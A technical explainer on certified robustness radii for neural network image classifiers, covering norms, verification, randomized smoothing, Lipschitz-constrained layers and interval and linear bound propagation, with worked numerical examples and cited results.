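# Certified robustness radii for neural networks: how they are computed and what they cost

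## What a certified radius says about a prediction

A certified robustness radius is a distance around an input within which a classifier's prediction provably cannot change. If an image classifier labels a photograph "dog" with a certified radius of 0.5, it gives the same label to every image within distance 0.5 of that photograph, including images nobody has tested. Researchers compute these radii because input changes too small for a person to see often change the predictions of ordinarily trained neural networks.

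A neural network classifier takes a list of d numbers, x, and produces a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score, and its margin is the winning score minus the runner-up's. For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, one number for each colour channel of each pixel. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, close to x, that the classifier gets wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to Biggio and colleagues, who treated evading a classifier as a minimisation problem, and to Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Computing an adversarial perturbation δ takes little computation, but small ones rarely turn up by chance, so random testing tends to miss them.

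Whether an input counts as "close" depends on the norm used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. A limit on the ℓ2 norm allows a big change to a few coordinates or a tiny change to many, while a limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets every coordinate change by the full limit at once. A radius means little without its norm, because robustness in one norm need not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model that withstands changes spread over the whole input may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

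### The true radius and the numbers on either side of it

The true robust radius at x is the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently:

r*(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : the prediction at x + δ differs from the prediction at x }

For a network of practical size nobody can expect to compute r* exactly, because exact verification is NP-complete even for networks built from the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero). One can, however, compute numbers on either side of it:

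certified radius ≤ true robust radius ≤ size of the smallest successful attack

Minimum-norm attacks give an upper bound on the true radius. They follow the network's gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so a misclassified input at distance 0.8 proves that the true radius is at most 0.8. A failed attack does not prove that the network is robust because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the search may have missed a better perturbation. The certified radius is a lower bound. It comes from a proof that covers every perturbation in the ball, so it does not depend on the strength of any attack, but it can be far smaller than the true radius.

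One keeps the largest radius when there are several valid certificates for the same classifier and input, and the smallest perturbation when several attacks succeed. Scionis and colleagues select the smallest successful perturbation for each input from a pool of attacks.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared certified ℓ∞ bounds with the true distance to the nearest misclassified input, using small networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best certified bound was less than half the true distance, so a network robust to changes of 0.1 would get a certificate for less than 0.05. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, certified bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful change found by attacks.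 For networks trained to optimise a certified bound, the factor was below 1.5. The gap between certified and actual robustness therefore depends on the network as well as the certifier, and training can shrink it.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports a similar measurement for a much larger model, a classifier for ImageNet, which is a benchmark of full-size photographs in a thousand classes. Cohen and colleagues attacked the classifier beyond its certified radii. Where the certified radius was R, they found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of images and within 2R for 53%. For about half the images, then, the certified radius was at least half the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The attack failed on the rest, so it is unknown whether they also have adversarial examples within 2R.

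### A case where the gap is zero

A two-class linear classifier computes the single score w·x + b and predicts one class if it is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ in size. Flipping the sign takes a change of at least |w·x + b|. Hence no perturbation shorter than

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

can alter the prediction. Moving straight towards the boundary by exactly this distance brings the score to zero, so the formula gives the true robust radius and not merely a lower bound.

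A linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5 gives the input x = (3, 4) a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The ℓ2 radius is the score divided by ‖w‖₂ = 5, which is 4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). The ℓ∞ radius is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 7, which is about 2.86.

Doubling w and b doubles the score but does not change the radius. A large margin therefore means little unless it is large relative to how fast the scores can change. For a deep network, the Lipschitz certificate replaces ‖w‖₂ with a proven upper bound on that rate. For a linear classifier with more than two classes, the radius is the smallest value obtained by dividing the predicted class's lead over each other class by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score.

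The linear case also shows that certifiability and robustness are different properties. Brau and colleagues observe that a linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certified radii are tiny if its margins are small. Conversely, a deep network trained with heavy data augmentation may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it.

### Checking a radius and finding one

A verifier takes a network, an input and a chosen radius ε, and tries to establish that the prediction holds throughout the ball of radius ε around the input. A certification procedure takes only the network and the input, and returns a radius. Brau and colleagues distinguish verification from certification in this way, but others use the terms more loosely.

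A verifier can find a radius by bisection, because a prediction that is stable out to ε is stable at every smaller distance. Each query tests the midpoint between the current lower and upper bounds. A proof raises the lower bound to that point, and a counterexample reduces the upper bound. Ten queries that each end in a proof or a counterexample narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001.

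*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to a small fully connected network and 1,000 MNIST images, with a precision of 0.001. It found the radius to that precision within the time limit for 160 images, and for 185 when the verifier could reuse information from earlier queries. The last radius proved in an unfinished run is still a valid certificate.

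A sound certifier never certifies a radius within which the prediction can change. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to certify a robust input but never certify one that is not robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) shows why. Let l* be the largest lead that any wrong class can gain over the right class within the ball, so that the input is robust when l* is negative. Computing l* is hard, so the method solves a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer L is at least as large as l*. If L is negative, l* must be negative too, and the certificate is valid. If L is not negative, l* could have either sign, so an input that is not certified may still be robust.

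The same reasoning bounds the share of a test set that is robust. On one MNIST network, Maleki and Adibi certified 22% of images with a computationally intensive verifier alone and 36% by trying a less intensive one first. At most 48% could be robust, so the true share lies between 36% and 48%, and 12% of the images remain undecided.

Verifiers and Lipschitz bounds give deterministic guarantees. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, gives a probabilistic one because it estimates the vote from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability α at 0.001, so each attempt at certification had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false radius. Over 10,000 test images, that allows at most ten false certificates on average. The guarantee depends on chance only through the noise samples. Unless the draw was unlucky, it covers every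 perturbation inside the radius, including any an attacker might choose. It applies only to the majority-vote classifier, and the underlying network may be as fragile as before.

### Stable is not the same as correct

Any of these guarantees can hold for a wrong prediction. If a model labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a certificate establishes that it will give the same wrong label to every image within the certified radius. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the same class has an infinite true robust radius at every input.

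Certifying that a prediction is correct would require the true label at prediction time, and Brau and colleagues see no current approach that comes close. Correctness can be checked only on labeled test data, and some definitions of the radius include it there. For example, in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measure the radius against the true label, so a misclassified input has radius zero. For correctly classified inputs, this gives the same radius as measuring against the predicted label.

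The standard summary for a test set is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it is the clean accuracy (for smoothing, minus the inputs on which the procedure abstains), and it cannot rise as r grows. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. They used the best classifier for each radius, so no single classifier achieved all four results. The figures come from three classifiers, with clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%.

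Comparing models at a single radius can also mislead, because their curves of accuracy against radius may cross. Scionis and colleagues measured robust accuracy with attacks and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved five or more places in the ranking when the ℓ2 radius was changed from the benchmark's usual value.

The average certified radius is the mean certified radius over the test set, with each misclassified input counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, so it summarizes that curve in one number. A model that certifies a radius of 1.0 on half the images and zero on the rest scores 0.5, the same as a model that certifies 0.5 on every image.

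Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a constant classifier can reach an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy samples. On a balanced two-class problem, they compare the constant classifier with one whose base network is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With 50 samples per certificate, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 its average is lower, 0.750 to 0.756, and with 200 it is higher again, 0.913 to 0.909. A metric that can rank a useless classifier above a decent one, depending on the sample count, should not be used to choose between methods. Sun and colleagues recommend that work on smoothing stop using it.

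### How large is a radius of 1.0?

Most work on images scales pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the original levels. An ℓ2 radius r limits the length of the whole perturbation, so if k coordinates change by the same amount, each can change by up to r/√k. For r = 1.0, Cohen and colleagues explain that a perturbation can change one pixel by 255 levels, ten by 80, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8. Spread evenly, the same radius allows a change of 4.6 levels in each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, but only about two thirds of a level in each of the roughly 150,000 coordinates of a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

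A perturbation that changes each of d coordinates by at most t has ℓ2 length at most t√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0090, or 2.3/255.

| ℓ∞ radius wanted on CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.435 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 |

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ one can work well at small radii. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 purely by converting an ℓ2 result. The best single network in its comparison, certified directly in ℓ∞, reached 53.9%. The converted results worsen quickly as the radius grows. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reports about 24%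 at 8/255 and only 10% at 16/255, which is what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 requires no division. The largest change to any single input coordinate is never more than the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation, so an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r is also an ℓ2 certificate of radius r. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is respectable on CIFAR-10, therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031. Conversions in both directions are safe, but the converted radius may be far smaller than the true radius in the new norm, so it is usually worth computing a certificate directly in the norm that matters.

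### Where the compute goes

Anyone who wants a larger certified radius can use more compute during training, for each certification or for each prediction. Lipschitz-bounded networks need constraints during training, but Brau and colleagues stress that one forward pass then yields both the prediction and its radius. Verifiers require extra compute for certification but not for prediction. In the bisection runs of Elsaleh and colleagues, certification averaged 316 seconds per image, or 234 with reuse, on a network that is tiny by current standards.

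Smoothing slows down both prediction and certification. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image from 100,000 noisy copies, while a prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds from 100 copies. Someone who only wants to report certified accuracy has to run certification once per test image, but a deployed system that must attach a radius to every answer has to run it for every input it receives.

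## Computing a radius from the network's Lipschitz constant

If F(x) is the list of class scores at x and L is the network's Lipschitz constant, every perturbation δ satisfies

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖δ‖₂

A given change to the input can therefore change the scores by only a limited amount. We can compute a certified radius from the margin at x and either L or any upper bound on L.

### From margin to radius

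Suppose the network predicts class A at x, and let B be any other class. A's lead over B, F_A − F_B, is the dot product of the score list with a vector that has 1 in position A, −1 in position B and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √(1² + 1²) = √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the scores by a distance t changes the lead by at most √2 · t. A perturbation δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, so it reduces the lead by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. A's lead over every class is at least the margin, so no class can overtake A within

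radius = margin / (√2 · L)

The √2 accounts for perturbations that lower the winning score and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. If the scores move a distance of 1 in that way, each changes by 0.707 and the gap shrinks by 1.414, compared with 1 if only one score moves.

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.6/1.414 ≈ 0.4243. This is just above the common benchmark radius of 108/255 ≈ 0.4235, so the input counts as certified at that radius. With a margin of 0.59, the radius would be 0.417 and the input would not count.

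Brau and colleagues extend the certificate to any ℓp norm by measuring L in that norm and replacing √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞ the divisor is 2L, because the winning score can fall by L‖δ‖∞ while the runner-up's rises by the same amount. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives an incorrect condition for ℓ∞ that would allow a radius four times as large. For example, a classifier with the two scores x and −x has L = 1 and a margin of 2 at x = 1. Its boundary is at x = 0, so the correct radius is 1, which equals margin/(2L).

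When the last layer is linear, treating it as a multi-class linear classifier can give a larger radius than the √2 formula with almost no extra computation. The calculation is the same as for a linear classifier, except that each lead is also divided by the Lipschitz bound of the earlier layers. The smallest result is the radius, and it is never smaller than the one from the √2 formula. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, define the radius of a multi-class network in this pairwise way.

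### Bounding L by a product

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so in practice one bounds it layer by layer. If g has constant L_g and f has constant L_f, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − y‖

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer Wx + b, the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the ℓ2 constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest singular value of W. ReLU has constant 1. A network that alternates linear layers with ReLU therefore has L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂. Software usually estimates each spectral norm by an iteration that approaches it from below, so the computed bound on L can be too small, which can make the reported radius too large.

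Other activations can have smaller constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, where some earlier papers used 1. Using 1 still gives a valid bound on L, but with four sigmoid layers that bound is 256 times larger than it would be with 1/4.

The product equals the true constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. If W₁ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and W₂ does the opposite, each has spectral norm 2 and the product is 4. But applying both leaves every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The overestimate compounds with depth. Twenty layers of spectral norm 2 give a bound of about a million, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only about 0.000007, while changing one pixel value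 by a single level out of 255 is a perturbation of length 0.0039.

Even a better estimate of L would leave an ordinary network with a small certified radius. Brau and colleagues measured how the margin of a ResNet-56, a conventionally trained image classifier, changed around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no sound method could certify a larger radius for that image, and L must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 103. A network built to have L ≤ 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

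Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz bound would make the network 1-Lipschitz but, as with a linear classifier, would not change the radius. To get a larger radius, the network has to be trained under the 1-Lipschitz constraint, with a loss that rewards large margins.

### Keeping every layer's constant at 1

If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Most designs aim for orthogonal weight matrices, those with WᵀW = I, because they preserve length exactly:

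‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²

All singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1, so a product of orthogonal matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and the product bound is tight. When a layer changes the number of coordinates, its weight matrix W is rectangular and can only be semi-orthogonal. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector if it adds coordinates, and never increases the length if it removes them.

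**A penalty in the loss.** Parseval networks, an early design, add the term (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss for each weight matrix, where the norm is the root of the summed squared entries. Brau and colleagues show that one gradient step on this penalty, with β and the step size both at 1/2, is

W ← W (I + ½(I − WᵀW))

This is also one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm, a standard way to find the nearest orthogonal matrix. It changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four steps. Running more than a few steps after each weight update would make training too slow, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. The matrices therefore end up close to orthogonal, but not guaranteed to be exactly so. Computing the radius then requires measuring the spectral norms and dividing by their product,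 which is 2.65 if twenty layers each have a norm of 1.05.

**A parameterisation.** Here the optimiser adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into a valid weight matrix. The block reflector of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, is short enough to work through. Take any matrix V with independent columns, and fewer columns than rows, and set

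P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ and W = I − 2P

P is symmetric, and multiplying out gives P² = P, since the middle factor VᵀV cancels one of the two inverses. Therefore

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I

and W is orthogonal whatever numbers V contains. With the single column V = (1, 2), VᵀV is 5 and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends (3, 4), which has length 5, to (−1.4, −4.8), which also has length 5. Gradient descent can adjust the entries of V freely, because no step can break the constraint.

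Not every orthogonal matrix has this form. W is always symmetric, since it reverses the directions spanned by V's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with A = θ − θᵀ, cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. Stacking layers partly makes up for these restrictions, since composing two reflections gives a rotation.

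Convolutions are harder because making the small kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Cayley and block reflector (BRO) layers use the Fourier transform to turn a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate small matrix multiplication at each frequency, then apply their formula to each matrix. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) instead uses the exponential I + A + A²/2 + …, where A is a convolution. The exponential is orthogonal whenever Aᵀ = −A, and SOC computes its terms by applying A repeatedly to the input. Almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers, from *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022), only rescale an unconstrained matrix P, dividing each column i by the square root of Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ. This guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1, and training tends to bring the result close to orthogonal.

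The table gives the leading terms of the number of multiplications in one training pass. They come from *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024), except those for BRO, which come from Lai and colleagues. The batch has b images of s × s pixels with c channels, and kernels are k × k. An ordinary convolution takes b·s²·c²·k² multiplications and no computation on the weights.

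| Layer | Work on the images | Work on the weights | Prediction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | b·s²·c²·k² | c³·k⁴ | same as an ordinary convolution |
| Cayley | b·s²·c² | s²·c³ | Fourier transforms on every pass |
| SOC | 5 × b·s²·c²·k² | c²·k² per iteration | about 12 convolutions per layer |
| BRO | b·s²·c² | κ·s²·c³, with κ at most 1 | Fourier transforms on every pass |

Doubling the number of channels multiplies the weight work by eight for AOL, Cayley and BRO, but only by four for SOC. For 3 × 3 kernels on 32 × 32 images, Cayley's weight term is about 13 times AOL's, and it grows with the size of the image. BRO reduces this term by giving V few columns, which makes κ small. The weight work does not depend on the batch size b, so it is a smaller share of the total for larger batches.

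Operation counts predict speed only roughly. When Prach and colleagues measured training times, SOC was about three times slower than an ordinary convolutional network, and small AOL models took about as long as ordinary ones. Cayley models took much longer per epoch. They also gave each method 24 hours of training on one A100 GPU and took the best of several model sizes. On CIFAR-10, SOC reached 66.3% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, against 61.5% for AOL and 61.1% for Cayley. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, AOL reached 79.9%, SOC 78.4% and Cayley 75.8%. The comparison predates BRO.

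SOC cuts its series off after 5 terms in training and 12 at prediction, and Lai and colleagues warn that this can leave a layer's Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. The BRO formula doesn't require this approximation.

**Optimisation on the orthogonal matrices.** The weights can also start orthogonal and stay so, if the optimiser only makes moves that preserve orthogonality. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. An ordinary step W − ηG would leave the set of orthogonal matrices. Instead the optimiser computes S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), for which Sᵀ = −S, and updates

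W ← W exp(−ηS)

The exponential is orthogonal, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays orthogonal after each update. In effect, the optimiser rotates W instead of adding an update to it as an ordinary optimiser would.

This method adds work only to the weight update, whereas a parameterised layer must evaluate its formula on every forward pass and differentiate through it on every backward pass. Hu and colleagues limit the added work to at most five matrix multiplications by truncating the exponential, which is accurate because the steps are small. They restore exact orthogonality once per epoch. Brau and colleagues know of no version of the method that acts directly on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt avoids convolutions and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting channels sideways.

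### What ReLU loses and how to get it back

Orthogonal weights alone do not make the certificate tight. With two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score that is zero on the boundary, the score at x is a certified radius. It equals the true distance to the boundary only if the score falls at the maximum rate of 1 along the shortest path there, which requires the network's gradient to have length 1 along that path.

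Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing it through the layers in reverse. In a 1-Lipschitz network no layer can lengthen the gradient, so any length lost at one layer can't be restored by another. ReLU passes the gradient through units with positive inputs and sets it to zero elsewhere. For example, if the second of two units is inactive, a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0), and its length drops from 1 to 0.6.

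Limiting each weight matrix to spectral norm 1 restricts the functions a ReLU network can compute. For example, an unconstrained network can compute the absolute value function as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The layer that turns x into (x, −x) has spectral norm √2, and so does the layer that adds the two results. Scaling both down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope and would certify half the radius. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network has weight matrices of norm at most 1, nondecreasing activations that act on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, then it computes a linear function. No choice of weights can therefore produce |x| under this constraint. They also found that constrained ReLU networks kept most activations positive during training and so behaved almost linearly.

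Their remedy, GroupSort, splits a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it preserves the gradient's length. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin or MinMax, and it computes the absolute value exactly when placed between two linear layers of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2 to give |x|.

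Residual layers, which add a correction to their input, offer another way round the problem. An ordinary residual layer x + f(x) can have a constant of 2 even if f is 1-Lipschitz, so a stack of them can double the bound at every layer. The convex potential layer (CPL) avoids this by subtracting a correction of a particular form:

x − (2/‖W‖₂²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

The layer's matrix of derivatives is I − (2/‖W‖₂²) WᵀDW, where D is diagonal with entries 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so those of the full matrix lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|, so ReLU does no harm when used this way. In the 24-hour comparison by Prach and colleagues, CPL came close to SOC on CIFAR-10, at 65.2%, and had the best result on Imagenette, at 82.4%.

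Both remedies have theoretical support. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function, although Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for ℓ∞ and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves the same property for ReLU residual networks on any closed and bounded set of inputs. It is unknown whether the property holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes requires.

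These theorems guarantee that good weights exist, but not that training will find them. Past a certain point, a more expressive activation may not help much. The thesis *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* proves that the commonly used activation has a shortcoming and proposes a replacement without it, but the replacement barely improved robust accuracy. Prach and colleagues found no sign that layers that can shrink the gradient, such as AOL and CPL, performed worse than orthogonal layers as a result. Layers with a built-in skip connection tended to perform better, which suggests that ease of training matters at least as much as preserving the gradient exactly.

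### Why attention does not fit

Transformers rely on attention, which replaces each token (a word fragment or image patch) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

One-dimensional tokens are enough to see why. Let token i have value xᵢ, and let the weight it gives to token j be proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). When xᵢ = 0, all N weights are equal and the output is the plain mean. A slight increase in xᵢ tilts the weights towards the larger tokens, and it does so faster the more spread out they are. The rate of change of output i with respect to xᵢ at this point is exactly

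1/N + variance of the tokens

For tokens 0, 10 and −10 the rate is 67. For 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667, and there is no upper limit.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so a vision transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on real images, but the constant depends on how large the tokens can get inside the network. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of the core attention operation by the larger of 1 and ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖), where q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors computed from the tokens. The bound is 1 when these vectors have length 1 and 100 when they have length 10. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs 1-Lipschitz attention layers, but each layer's permitted step size depends on the range of its inputs, so a designer has to track that range through the whole network.

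Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance and used the same weights for queries and keys. Their version has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but the ℓ2 bound grows with the number of tokens N roughly as √N · log N. The gain of layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, also grows without limit as the values within a token become more alike. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

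### One forward pass per certificate

Almost all the computation for a Lipschitz certificate happens during training. After training, one can compute an AOL layer's constrained weights once and store them, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. Cayley and BRO layers still need Fourier transforms for each prediction, and SOC layers still need repeated convolutions. Once the network has made its prediction, computing the radius takes only one subtraction and one division. More computation on an input cannot enlarge this radius, because training has already fixed both the margin and the bound on L.

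Massena and colleagues compared the speed and guarantees of a Lipschitz network with those of randomized smoothing applied to an unconstrained network. The task was to label every pixel in street scenes of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Computing both the labels and the guarantee took about 0.1 seconds per image with the Lipschitz network and about 60 seconds with smoothing. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz network guaranteed that 81.8% of pixels would keep a correct label, compared with 83.1% for smoothing. The gap was wider at a radius of 0.17, with 77.3% for the Lipschitz network and 84.8% for smoothing.

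Those results mix the effect of the certificate with that of the network, so Massena and colleagues also applied both certificates to a single Lipschitz network, using small photographs of pets. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to guarantee more than the Lipschitz bound did, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower.

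## Computing a radius by bounding each layer's outputs

To certify a radius ε at an input, it is enough to bound what the network can output within the ball of radius ε around that input, whereas a Lipschitz bound has to hold for every pair of inputs. For each layer, bound propagation computes a region that contains every value the neurons can take when the input is in that ball. If the predicted class has the highest score throughout the final region, ε is a certified radius. The method works on an ordinary ReLU network, although the certified radius may be tiny if the network wasn't trained to keep the bounds tight.

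### Propagating intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, the limits on input coordinate i are xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. To pass them through an affine layer Wz + b, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, track the centre μ and half-width r of each interval:

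μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Each output's new half-width is the furthest that output can move from its midpoint when the layer's inputs vary within their intervals. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(2z₁ − z₂), with z₁ between 0 and 1 and z₂ between 1 and 3, the interval for the ReLU's input has centre 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1 and half-width 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The input therefore lies in [−3, 1], and the output lies in [0, 1].

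For an ℓ2 ball, each half-width in the first layer is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the corresponding row of W, and the calculation for later layers is unchanged. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

Comparing the final intervals of two classes can underestimate how far one score leads the other. Suppose the last layer computes the scores z + 1 and z, with z between 0 and 1. The separate intervals are [1, 2] and [0, 1], so the guaranteed lead is 0, but subtracting the formulas first shows that the lead is always 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last linear layer with the subtraction and bound each lead directly.

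The same kind of loss occurs in earlier layers, where merging doesn't help. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 2), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1.5), margin = h₁ − h₂

The margin is 0.5 at x = 0 and stays there until x falls to −1.5, where h₂ reaches zero. It then shrinks, reaching zero at x = −2. The true radius is 2 if a tie counts as a change of prediction.

For ε up to 1.5, IBP places h₁ between 2 − ε and 2 + ε, and h₂ between 1.5 − ε and 1.5 + ε. Subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives

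margin ≥ (2 − ε) − (1.5 + ε) = 0.5 − 2ε

This is positive only for ε below 0.25, an eighth of the true radius. The smallest h₁ occurs at x = −ε and the largest h₂ at x = +ε, so no single input produces both. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not that both neurons depend on the same x. The product Lipschitz bound also gives 0.25, since the first layer has spectral norm √2 and 0.5/(√2 × √2) = 0.25.

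In a deep network, these losses build up from layer to layer. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) reports average IBP radii on MNIST as a percentage of a maximum radius of 0.4. The average was about 0.001% for a conventionally trained network and around 95% for networks trained to keep their IBP bounds tight. IBP alone is therefore of little use on a network trained without it.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

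Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. IBP carries intervals forward from input to output. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes linear methods as instead carrying two linear functions backward from output to input.

Let y be the input to a ReLU, with known limits l and u. If l is at least zero, the output equals y, and if u is at most zero, the output is 0. The ReLU is linear in both cases and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the triangle relaxation replaces it with three inequalities:

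h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

The last line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which contains the graph of the ReLU between the limits. Its area is |l|u/2, so the relaxation is nearly exact when either limit is close to zero.

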